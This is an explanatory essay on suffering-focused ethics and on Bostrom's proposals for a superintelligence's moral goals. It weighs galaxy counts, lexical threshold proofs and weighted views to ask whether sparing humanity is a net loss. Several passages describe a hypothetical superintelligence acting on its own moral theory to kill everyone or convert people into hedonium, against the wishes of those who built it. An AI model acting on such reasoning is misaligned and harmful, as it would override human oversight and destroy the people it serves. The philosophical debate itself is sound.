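# Suffering-focused views on which preserving humanity is a net moral loss

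## Moral targets for a superintelligence and the small cost of sparing humanity

Suffering-focused views are moral views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Some only give suffering more weight than happiness. Others are strictly negative utilitarian, which means that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and happiness counts for nothing. On some suffering-focused views, humanity's survival is a net moral loss because people suffer, may take animals that suffer to other planets, and may build digital minds that suffer, possibly in enormous numbers. This judgement about how good or bad a future would be does not by itself settle what anyone should do, and many people who hold suffering-focused views want humanity preserved.

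The claim is especially stark in the debate over what goal to give a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) concluded that such a machine might kill everyone if it simply did what is morally best. He suggested a compromise that would spare humanity by giving up about one part in a hundred billion of the good the machine could do. That loss is tiny if happiness and suffering count equally, but on some suffering-focused views the harm from sparing humanity could outweigh everything else the machine achieves.

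### Telling a machine to do what is right

Bostrom argued that we know too little about morality to trust anyone's present convictions when choosing the final goal of the first superintelligence, a choice that might settle the whole future. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He therefore looked for goals that leave the superintelligence to work out the details. A leading candidate was AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer.

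Humanity's improved wishes might still be bad. Bostrom worried in particular that an ungenerous minority could block the machine from protecting animals or digital minds. The moral rightness target avoids this by leaving out human wishes. It instructs the machine to do whatever is morally best, using its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Bostrom suggested that a machine that found no objective moral truths could shut itself down or go back to extrapolating what people want.

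Such an instruction can go very badly for the people who give it, since what is right may differ from anything they want or would want after long reflection. So Bostrom also considered a milder version, the moral permissibility target, in which the machine works out which actions are morally permissible and takes the one that humanity's extrapolated wishes favour. It shuts down in a controlled way if part of the instruction has no clear meaning, if there are no moral truths, or if building the machine was itself wrong.

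Whether this target would keep people alive depends on which moral theory is correct, even though nearly everyone would prefer to survive. Some theories are satisficing, which means that any action is permissible as long as it respects a few basic constraints. These theories permit a wide range of futures, and the machine can choose among them according to human preferences. Other theories are maximising, which means that only the action with the best consequences is permissible. Suppose the machine can bring about a future worth 1,000 units in which everyone dies, or a future worth 999 in which humanity survives. A maximising theory rules out the second future whatever people prefer, because human preferences could only break exact ties.

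Bostrom illustrated the danger with what he called hedonistic consequentialism, better known as classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act yields the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, with both weighted equally. A superintelligence acting on this view would look for the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per unit of resources. Carl Shulman, who writes on AI and the long-term future, named such matter hedonium. Nobody knows what it would look like. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggested that the best arrangement of matter might be as large as a planet, or might be a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief and simple experience of bliss.

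It would be a strange coincidence if human beings were the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Even a human brain running as software would use computing power inefficiently. Large parts of the cortex process high-resolution vision, for instance, yet people with blurred vision or none seem to be just as aware as anyone else, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. So uploading everyone would not save them. The machine would turn everything it could reach into hedonium, including people, who would lose both their current lives and the chance of far longer and richer ones.

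Rewording the instruction does not obviously help. Bostrom tried "Do whatever we would have had most reason to ask the AI to do." But some philosophers think that a person always has most reason to do what is morally best, and if they are right, this instruction is equivalent to the moral rightness target. The danger could arise even if the machine were uncertain about classical utilitarianism, because it would act on the probabilities it assigned to different ethical theories, and a maximising theory might outweigh the others.

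Keeping humanity alive therefore takes an extra rule, a preservation requirement, under which the superintelligence must preserve humanity whatever else it does. If classical utilitarianism is true and the machine could do more good without people, this rule requires it to act wrongly. Bostrom accepted this, and wrote that someone who wants humanity spared in that situation does not have an unconditional preference for acting permissibly, but can still place great weight on morality.

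### One galaxy out of how many?

Bostrom thought so because sparing humanity would take up very little of the universe. Suppose the machine converted almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium and left only a preserve, say the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. Humanity would have one galaxy in which to build civilisations that could last for billions of years and where, as he described it, both people and nonhuman animals could thrive.

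The figure of a hundred billion was too high, because it should count only galaxies in the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated its size in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that now lie more than 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe extends further, to 46.4 billion light years, because astronomers see light that set out when everything was closer together. From an estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, Ord calculated that there are about 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe and 17.5 billion in the affectable one, which he rounded to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also used 20 billion, and noted that on a theory that adds up value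 region by region, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

So the share is 1 in 20 billion, which is five times what Bostrom's number implied but still tiny. Ord estimates that cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, so a classical utilitarian machine would lose about as much by giving up the Milky Way as by setting out four months late.

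The Milky Way's share could be larger than 1 in 20 billion for a few reasons. It is a large galaxy, and measured by starlight, Ord's figures put it at roughly one part in a billion of the affectable universe. Travel speed has a bigger effect, since spacecraft moving at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 20 million galaxies. All of these limits also assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. None of this makes the share large, so 1 in 20 billion is good enough as a rough estimate.

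### Is a small fraction a small loss?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, thought the appeal to fractions was a mistake. He imagined Bostrom writing the last lines of the machine's code and deciding between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The other galaxies are the same in both futures, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way. It might hold 10<sup>24</sup> beings who thrive for trillions of years, or 10<sup>45</sup> beings who are happier still for about as long. Choosing the smaller population would then be far more immoral than any other act in the planet's history. The hedonium elsewhere would not excuse it, just as a murderer is not excused because seven billion other people are still alive.

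Häggström shared the wish to spare the Milky Way from being turned into hedonium, and he admitted that the argument from fractions might tempt him too. But he objected that someone who chooses to spare it can't also claim to give morality great weight.

If the morality is classical utilitarianism, he seems to be right. The theory adds up amounts of happiness and suffering, so how bad a loss is doesn't depend on its share of some larger total. That share does matter when the whole total is at stake. Bostrom observed that the morally best plan may be so demanding that nobody would ever carry it out, in which case it could be morally better to promote a plan that is nearly as good and more likely to happen. If leaving out the Milky Way gives up one 20-billionth of the value, even a classical utilitarian should favour leaving it out if doing so raises the chance of success by more than about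 one part in 20 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom later defended a compromise on similar grounds. They compared three policies for a world with digital minds that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources: give everything to humans, give everything to the digital minds, or give 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The split is about 99.99% as good as the best option for a utilitarian who maximises total welfare. It is perhaps over 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human standpoint, because 0.01% of the resources would still be a vast amount. If there were 20 billion galaxies to divide, humans would get 2 million, far more than if they kept only the Milky Way. People who don't know which moral theory is true, or who have to bargain with others, have good reason to agree to the split in advance.

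But these are reasons for agreeing to a compromise beforehand. In Häggström's case, the time for agreeing has passed, and one person chooses between two programs that are both certain to work. Shulman and Bostrom recognised this difference and left open whether carrying out a compromise that had looked attractive beforehand would be morally permissible.

### What the bargain takes for granted

Häggström and Bostrom disagree about how to count a loss of happiness, but both assume that the superintelligence would fill the other galaxies with something good and that humanity would do something good, though less efficiently, with its own galaxy.

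The claim that sparing humanity sacrifices little assumes, among other things, that happiness elsewhere counts as a gain. The human share looks tiny because it is compared with billions of galaxies full of pleasure. If pleasure has no value, the pleasure in those galaxies adds none, so there is no vast total that makes the human share small.

The other assumption is that the human share has a value of at least zero. In Bostrom's compromise, the machine at worst forgoes the hedonium it could have made out of the Milky Way. The loss is limited to that amount only if what happens in the human galaxy is neutral or good on balance. If the human galaxy is net negative, meaning worse on a given view than if nothing had existed in its place, the harm done there adds to the forgone hedonium and the total loss exceeds one galaxy's worth.

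A person can think the human share might have negative value without holding a suffering-focused view. In a footnote, Häggström imagined a superintelligence that accepts classical utilitarianism and then discovers that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total would be zero, in a universe with no sentient beings, so the machine would set out to exterminate them all. Most people report being fairly happy, but he suggested that evolution may have deluded them. He offered this as a possibility and gave no evidence. The assumption that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys is also far stronger than is needed to doubt the value of the human share, since it rules out hedonium as well as happy humans.

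If the human galaxy were the only bad one, a classical utilitarian would still have little to worry about, because they accept offsetting, which means making up for suffering in one place or life with happiness in another. Unless the misery in the Milky Way were on a completely different scale from the bliss outside it, the hedonium in a few neighbouring galaxies would offset it, and this would use up only a tiny share of the happiness in the other 20 billion.

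Suffering-focused views restrict this move or forbid it. Strict negative utilitarians reject both assumptions. They think the hedonium is no gain, and that a galaxy with any suffering in it is worse than an empty one, however happy its inhabitants are otherwise. Others agree that happiness is a gain but deny that the human share must be worth at least zero. Some of them multiply suffering by a finite factor (a weighted view), so their verdict depends on that factor and on how much suffering the human galaxy would contain. The rest think that no amount of good can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity (a lexical threshold view).

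The amount of suffering in a preserve for humanity could be very large. A whole galaxy would leave room for an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and the animals that Bostrom pictured thriving in the preserve might suffer there instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that any widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe from some suffering-focused perspectives, no matter who received them, while people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock would consider it a waste to leave planets empty.

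They also described a theory on which a tiny amount of suffering does great damage, even though suffering weighs no more than happiness at small scales. The theory adds up the good and the bad separately and puts an upper limit only on the value of the good, so low that a single star system of flourishing people gets at least halfway to it. A civilisation spanning 10<sup>22</sup> stars can then lose half of all the value it could have had by devoting one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources to misery. The Milky Way is a far larger share of those resources than that.

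Shulman and Bostrom argued that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, and that avoiding those lives matters a great deal on many moral views. They concluded that a consensus policy should include safeguards against the efficient production of misery, even if they somewhat disadvantage humans. These safeguards would keep the worst lives out of the human galaxy, but a strict negative utilitarian would still count every ordinary pain that remained.

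## Formal arguments that some suffering cannot be outweighed

Reserving the Milky Way for humanity is a small concession only if happiness elsewhere can make up for the suffering inside it. People who think it can't, or that it would take far more happiness than suffering, hold one of four positions. These positions rest on different reasons, so an objection that defeats one often doesn't apply to the others.

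### Four positions on happiness and suffering

The most radical position is that some things are bad but nothing has positive value, so the best any life or world can be is free of bad things. Epicurus and many Buddhist thinkers held views close to this. More recently, the philosopher Simon Knutsson has argued that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. Lukas Gloor, who researches ways to prevent future suffering, has defended "tranquilism", the view that an experience is as good as it can be when the person having it does not crave any change to it.

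The best argument for this position is based on what pleasures do for people. A drink pleases someone who is thirsty and a film pleases someone who is bored, and in both cases the pleasure removes something that bothered them. Someone lying contentedly in the sun could be having far more intense pleasures, but she isn't bothered by lacking them, so it is hard to say what is wrong with her experience. The argument is less convincing for pleasures that nobody was missing. A good joke seems to improve a contented afternoon, and a defender of the position has to say either that the afternoon contained an unnoticed disturbance or that the improvement is an illusion.

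The usual source for strict negative utilitarianism is Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and he saw no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also rejected the utilitarian practice of treating pain as negative pleasure on a single scale, and especially objected to weighing one person's pain against another's pleasure. This last objection is probably the best argument for the view. If a thousand people enjoy a festival and one person suffers for it, their enjoyment does nothing for the person who suffers.

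But the same point also counts against strict negative utilitarianism, which would let one person suffer agony to spare enough other people a headache. The point also gives no reason to stop someone from accepting pain for the sake of her own later pleasure.

Popper was not a utilitarian. The name "negative utilitarianism" comes from R. N. Smart, who objected that the principle would recommend destroying the world. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord read Popper as offering only a rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputed this reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, because Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and said that all moral urgency is based on the urgency of suffering. Ord also wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported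 negative utilitarianism. Knutsson replied with a list of philosophers who have held it or something like it, including Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger.

The weighted view is attractive mainly because a finite factor gives the relief of suffering priority while still allowing ordinary trade-offs, such as enduring a painful climb for the scenery. Jamie Mayerfeld's *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) defends a position of this sort. But giving a unit of suffering three times the weight of a unit of happiness makes sense only if something other than moral importance fixes the size of the units, and there is no agreed way to do that.

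The factor also has to apply to what is good for each person, not only to morality. Suppose everyone in a town accepts one unit of pain for two units of happiness, and each is better off as a result. With a moral factor of three, the town is nevertheless worse by one unit per person.

The lexical threshold view allows trade-offs only for milder suffering. Its best informal support comes from people who have been through the most extreme kinds. One man with cluster headaches compared the pain to a pencil constantly pushing into his eyeball, and said he had thought of jumping off a building to end it. Knutsson (2016) separated two claims about such extremes. The first is that some bad things are worse than any amount of lesser bad things, as torture might be worse than any amount of mild discomfort. The second is that no amount of good can counterbalance some bad things. A person could accept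 the first claim and still think enough bliss makes up for torture.

### Absent pains and absent pleasures

The philosopher David Benatar took another route to pessimism in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that starting a life harms the person if the life contains any pain, however happy it is otherwise. He agreed that pleasure is good and pain is bad for people who exist, but he saw an asymmetry for people who never exist. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is there to miss out on it. Coming into existence therefore brings pains whose absence would have been good, and pleasures whose absence would not have been bad.

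He argues that the asymmetry explains some common judgements. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but few think that couples have a duty to create happy children. People feel sorry for the inhabitants of a distant country who suffer, but they don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. Critics answer that other principles explain these judgements equally well, such as the principle that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit. They also argue that if the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, the absence of pleasure could be bad without being bad for anyone.

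Even if Benatar is right, his asymmetry counts against creating new people, not against letting living people carry on. He thinks death is bad for the person who dies. On his view, happy people having children across the Milky Way would be a long series of harms, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence should kill the people who would start that series.

### From slightly bad lives to tortured ones

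The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derived a lexical threshold from five premises, each of which he finds plausible to some extent. He compared populations by how many people live at each level of lifetime welfare. Lives above a zero level are worth living, and lives below it are not. The premises are:

- Completeness: for any populations A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A.
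- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same people to both A and B never changes how they compare.
- The torture premise (Mogensen's abbreviation is CON-RRC): some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- The outweighing premise (AO): for any group of good lives and any level of welfare below zero, adding the good lives makes the world worse if enough lives at that low level come with them.

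The torture premise is incompatible with what population ethicists call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. According to that conclusion, ten billion long lives of unbroken agony are better than some vast number of lives just short of being worth living.

A lousy life is one that falls just short. The proof begins by supposing that one tortured life is at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say 1,000. By Separability, adding a tortured life to each side leaves the comparison unchanged, and so does adding 1,000 lousy lives to each side. By Transitivity, two tortured lives are then at least as good as 2,000 lousy ones. Repeating the step shows that three tortured lives are at least as good as 3,000 lousy ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives. But by the torture premise, some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. The supposition must therefore be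 false, and by Completeness a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.

Now add a group of good lives to the world, as large and as happy as anyone can imagine. By the outweighing premise, some number of lousy lives would make this addition bad overall. A single tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so putting it in their place makes the world worse still. If X is the existing population, Y is the group of good lives, n is the number of lousy lives and ≻ means "is better than", then:

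X ≻ X + Y + *n* lousy lives ≻ X + Y + 1 tortured life

So no number of good lives makes up for one tortured life. The proof derives this limit on good lives from a comparison between bad lives, which supplies the missing step between Knutsson's two claims. To apply the proof to Bostrom's bargain, let X be an empty universe and let Y be all the happy beings in 20 billion galaxies, assuming that hedonium counts as good lives. If the human galaxy contains one tortured life, the whole universe is worse than an empty one.

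Avoiding this result requires rejecting a premise. Mogensen can't take rejecting Transitivity seriously. Rejecting Separability has the strange consequence that the value of creating people could depend on how well others lived in places and times that nobody can now affect. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point by saying that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

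Mogensen finds it more plausible to reject Completeness and hold that some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. But the proof needs Completeness only to extend its conclusion from many tortured lives to one. Without it, the other premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of good makes up for. Ten billion would be a reasonable value for that number, given how philosophers usually state the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> expected future people, of whom ten billion would be one in a billion billion.

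Someone who rejects the torture premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as classical utilitarians do. A middle position is that enough tortured lives are neither better nor worse than enough lousy ones, which also requires rejecting Completeness. Even then, if the future would contain enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to end now, however well everyone else would have lived.

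The remaining option is to reject the outweighing premise and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. Mogensen showed how this could work by writing each person's welfare as an ordered pair (*a*, *b*). The first number measures how well the life goes in deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. Each number is summed separately across a population. The population with the higher first total is better, and the second totals matter only if the first are tied.

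Suppose a superb life is (5, 20) and a lousy life is (0, −1). One superb life and a million lousy ones add up to (5, −999,980), which is still better than nothing because 5 is greater than 0. If a tortured life is (−5, −100), two superb lives outweigh it. Good lives can therefore still outweigh terrible ones, and no number of animals with slightly bad lives could outweigh the best human lives.

If none of these options appeals, one can accept the conclusion. Mogensen wrote that the "greatest cost" of accepting it is that it appears to support the view that human extinction, or the extinction of all sentient life, would be desirable. He gave two reasons why this might be less of a problem than it seems. The threshold could be so extreme that perhaps no life will ever be bad enough to reach it. The conclusion is also about which populations are better, not about what anyone should do, so there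 may be independent reasons to preserve humanity. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding added that the conclusion compares tortured lives only with good lives, not with murder or violated rights, so someone could accept it and still think that killing everyone would be worse.

Mogensen also doubted that people already believe the conclusion. Its defenders sometimes appeal to stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, but Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child. When he instead imagines that the child is suffering in a far-off country, and that a rescue would happen to destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness isn't worth the child's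 suffering. Vinding replied that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst suffering, so the story doesn't test a threshold set much higher.

### Does utilitarianism require offsetting?

Mogensen's proof uses premises about populations that a utilitarian could reject. In October 2025 the writer Aaron Bergman argued that utilitarianism itself leaves open whether enough happiness can offset any suffering, although many people assume that offsetting follows from it. He listed five core premises: only consequences make acts right or wrong; only welfare matters; everyone's welfare matters equally; the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it; and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum. Bergman argued that offsetting follows from these premises only if welfare behaves like the real numbers, where enough small positive amounts always outweigh any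 negative amount.

He proved the point with a counterexample, which also uses ordered pairs. Each outcome is a pair (*S*, *H*), where *S* counts instances of catastrophic suffering and *H* is ordinary happiness minus ordinary suffering. Pairs add component by component, and it makes no difference whose welfare they record. The outcome with the lower *S* is better, and *H* matters only when *S* is equal. An outcome of (0, −5), which contains only mild suffering, is therefore better than (1, 10<sup>100</sup>), which contains one instance of catastrophic suffering and a vast amount of happiness. All five premises hold, but no increase in *H* can offset a rise in *S*.

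Bergman and Mogensen use nearly the same mathematics to reach opposite results. In Mogensen's pairs, the first number can be positive, so deep goods can cancel deep bads, whereas Bergman's first number counts only suffering and can never fall below zero. The results differ because of which experiences the first number counts, not because the ordering itself favours suffering. Bergman's counterexample therefore shows that a utilitarian can consistently reject offsetting, but not that they should.

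A common reply appeals to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, outcomes can be assigned real numbers so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. If rationality requires the axioms, it seems that welfare must behave like real numbers. But one of the axioms, continuity, rules out lexical orderings from the start. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

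Bergman's ordering of the pairs violates continuity. Let A be (0, 100), B be (0, 0) and C be (1, 0). A gamble with probability *p* of A, and otherwise C, has an expected value of (1 − *p*, 100*p*). If *p* is less than 1, the first number is above zero and the gamble is worse than B, but if *p* equals 1, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No probability makes the gamble and B equally good. Bergman argued that this isn't irrational in any damaging sense, because the ordering is still complete and transitive, and nobody could use a series of trades to leave a person who held it worse off by their own standards.

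To argue that some suffering cannot be outweighed, Bergman imagined a perfectly rational and self-interested being who will live through every life in the world. He asked whether it would accept 70 years of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of bliss afterwards. Bergman thought that he himself would refuse, and would still refuse if he were ideally rational. He called this an appeal to intuition, not a proof. The intuition is also a weak guide to whether a vast amount of bliss would be enough or no amount would, because people struggle to imagine the difference between a billion years of bliss and a billion billion.

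That difference may not matter much in practice. Bergman suggested that the happiness needed to offset suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold, so offsetting suffering just below it might take more happy lives than the universe could hold. A weighted view with a high enough weight on suffering would lead to nearly the same choices without a threshold.

### Tiny probabilities of extreme suffering

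MacAskill objected that lexical views make the smallest risks decisive. His example is a choice between guaranteeing a trillion lives of bliss and removing a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance that someone will live a life of suffering. If no amount of bliss can outweigh such a life, it seems that no amount can outweigh any chance of it, so one should remove the chance. MacAskill thought this conclusion was clearly wrong.

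Bergman accepted the implication. He reasoned that if a one in ten billion chance of lifelong torture is worth taking for one blissful life, then one certain lifetime of torture is worth accepting for ten billion blissful lives, and he rejected that trade. This assumes that risks scale up in the ordinary way. Vinding preferred to separate the question of value from that of tiny probabilities, which most theories struggle to handle. He replaced the tiny chance with a certainty and said he would prevent one lifetime of extreme torture rather than create trillions upon trillions of blissful lives.

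Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This keeps the ranking of outcomes but gives up the ordinary rule for calculating expected value. It would also allow a person to accept a long series of risks, each below the cut-off, that together make a catastrophe almost certain.

A practical version of the objection is harder to answer. Almost every choice slightly changes the probability of extreme suffering. One reader of Bergman's argument pointed out that someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would have to work out which flavour led to less expected torture, and could consider taste only if the two were exactly tied. The lexical threshold view is supposed to allow ordinary trade-offs below the threshold, but if tiny probabilities count, those trade-offs would almost never affect which option to choose.

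Risk also undermines a technical advantage of lexical views. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations satisfies a set of plausible conditions. The theorems assume that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare, and lexical views can escape them by denying this. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Elliott Thornley showed that this escape fails when the theorems are extended to gambles over populations, because probabilities can change in small steps even if welfare can't.

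### Small steps from agony to a pinprick

Ord argued that a threshold beyond which happiness cannot outweigh suffering requires a strange jump in how bad pain is. He considered a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Someone who believes that happiness can outweigh a pinprick but not agony must therefore say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable increase in pain makes things infinitely worse.

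Vinding replied that Ord had assumed that real numbers measure the badness of pain, which lexical views deny. These views need only hold that some suffering is worse than any number of lesser pains, not that it is "infinitely" worse. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle what happens along the series.

*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) uses a result by Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to argue that some suffering can be worse than any amount of milder suffering without an abrupt break between the two. In one example, no amount of toe-stubbing is as bad as three seconds of torment, but enough of it is as bad as one second. Enough one-second episodes of torment are as bad as a two-second episode, and enough two-second episodes are as bad as a three-second one, so no single step in the series contains a break.

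This works only without Separability. Suppose one second of torment is no worse than 1,000 stubbed toes. If each second adds its badness independently, three seconds are no worse than 3,000 stubbed toes, which contradicts the starting assumption. Thornley applied the same reasoning to whole lives in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. Giving up Separability is quite plausible for moments within one life, since three continuous seconds of torment may be worse than three separate ones. It is harder to give up for whole populations. Vinding suggested that the total badness of mildly bad lives might level off as their number grows, but then how much one such life matters depends on how many others exist. Mogensen's proof needs Separability, so nobody can use both it and Vinding's reply for the same populations.

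Other defenders accept a sharp break and try to make it plausible. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a proposal by Justin Klocksiem, who puts the break between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, noted that the break need not correspond to a precise physical cause, such as an object reaching a certain temperature, because the threshold can depend on how bad an experience feels. The threshold could also be vague. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, examined arguments like Ord's in logics with truth values besides true and false. In such a logic, the claim that a pain has crossed the threshold could become gradually truer along the series. *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2025) argues that Theravāda Buddhists will reject the assumption of small steps.

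Thornley thinks that people who accept offsetting have a similar problem. A long life of extreme highs and lows might be just worth living, but adding pain one second at a time will eventually make it not worth living. If any two populations can be compared, then somewhere in this series a single life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain. Sharp breaks are therefore not unique to lexical views. For a classical utilitarian, though, replacing a life just worth living with one just below that level loses only a second's worth of value, whereas on a lexical view, crossing the threshold can outweigh all the happiness in the universe.

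### Utopias, pinpricks and torture

Ord objected to strict negative utilitarianism with the example of a utopia that has no suffering. Something threatens to remove nearly all its happiness and leave its inhabitants with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. They wouldn't suffer, so a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this loss. Ord called the view "devastatingly callous". He thought letting happiness break ties would hardly help, because preventing a single prick from a rose thorn would still justify giving up the whole utopia.

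Vinding replied that words like "threat" and "lose" make readers imagine disappointed people, and that readers may also favour whichever world already exists. He suggested starting with no world and choosing to create either blissful people or perfectly untroubled ones. Creating the untroubled people is then less obviously a mistake. But a strict negative utilitarian must also be indifferent in Ord's case, where the happy people already exist.

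In *Against negative utilitarianism*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) looked for a counterexample to negative utilitarianism that has no equivalent against classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. If the torture is as bad as ten billion pinpricks, a strict negative utilitarian must choose the torture once there are more than ten billion people. Weighted views avoid this because they count the bliss, unless the extra weight they give suffering is enormous. Lexical threshold views avoid it because, on those views, no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture.

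In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding argued that classical utilitarians face a worse problem. Suppose we must choose between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one extra moment of mild pleasure. For everyone but that one person, the torture and the intense pleasure cancel out. With a large enough population, the extra moments of mild pleasure therefore outweigh the one person's torture, and a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome. Gustafsson had answered a milder version of this case by saying that most people would think pleasures that truly match the pains outweigh them. Vinding objected that this assumes what classical utilitarians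 need to prove.

Gustafsson raised a separate case against lexical views. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A lexical view favours the century of pain, however many people endure it. Vinding replied that if the threshold separates discomfort from genuine pain, as Klocksiem thinks, the century contains only discomfort. But most people who believe in a threshold put it far higher, and on their view the century is one of near-torture. Vinding also replied that a view without an abrupt break need not treat one brief pain as beyond compensation, but this reply brings back the difficulty about Separability.

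*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, an essay written in response to Bergman, adds that basing the threshold on total suffering instead of intensity doesn't help. If many lesser pains can together cross the threshold, then people in a world just short of it must give up any amount of joy to stop one more person stepping on a Lego brick. Bergman replied that suffering just below the threshold might feel very different from suffering just above it, so a series of ever smaller improvements to extreme suffering might never reach the level below. He had no direct evidence for this claim about what pain is like. After readers of his original argument raised the same difficulty, he wrote that he was noticeably less confident that any suffering is beyond compensation, though he had not given up the idea.

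## Calculating the cost of keeping humanity under each view

If enough happiness can make up for any suffering, the moral loss from sparing humanity can be calculated from how much of the universe humanity receives, how much happiness and suffering that share would contain, what the superintelligence could have made there instead, and how heavily suffering counts. Nobody knows most of these quantities, so the numbers below are illustrative, apart from the galaxy count. They help show how extreme the quantities would have to be for the loss from sparing humanity to exceed the value of everything else the superintelligence achieves.

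### The cost when suffering has a finite weight

Let the machine's resources total 1, and let humanity receive a share *s*. Each unit of resources turned into hedonium yields 1 unit of happiness. Each unit given to humanity yields *g* units of happiness and other goods, and *d* units of suffering. Suffering has a weight of *k*, which is 1 for a classical utilitarian and higher on a weighted view.

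Hedonium everywhere has a value of 1. If humanity keeps its share, the value is (1 − *s*) + *s*(*g* − *kd*). The cost of sparing humanity is the difference between the two:

cost = *s*(1 − *g* + *kd*)

Inside the brackets, 1 is the hedonium the machine forgoes, *g* is the value regained through human happiness, and *kd* is the weighted harm. A cost above 1 exceeds the whole value of the machine's project, so the result is worse than an empty universe.

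Suppose humanity keeps only the Milky Way, one of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimated to be within reach, and that *g* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.01. For a classical utilitarian, the human galaxy is then 9% as good as a galaxy of hedonium. This fits MacAskill's expectation that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

If *k* is 1, the bracketed term is 0.91, so sparing humanity costs 0.91 galaxies of hedonium, or 1 part in 22 billion of the whole. If *k* is 1,000, the term is 10.9 and the cost is about 1 part in 1.8 billion. The human galaxy is net negative whenever *k* is above 10, and at 1,000 it takes the hedonium in about ten other galaxies to offset the harm. MacAskill's draft work on moral uncertainty reached a weight of roughly 4 to 10, which puts the cost between 0.94 galaxies and one galaxy.

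The cost would exceed the whole only if *k* were above about 2 trillion. Offsetting one second of suffering would then take more than 60,000 years of equally intense happiness. Measured by starlight, the Milky Way's share is closer to one part in a billion, which lowers the required *k* to about 100 billion.

### How much suffering could one galaxy hold?

The weight and the amount of suffering affect the cost only through their product, so a thousandfold increase in either has the same effect. The value of 0.01 for *d* could describe either a galaxy with a little suffering everywhere or a 1 in 100 chance that the whole galaxy produces suffering as efficiently as hedonium produces happiness.

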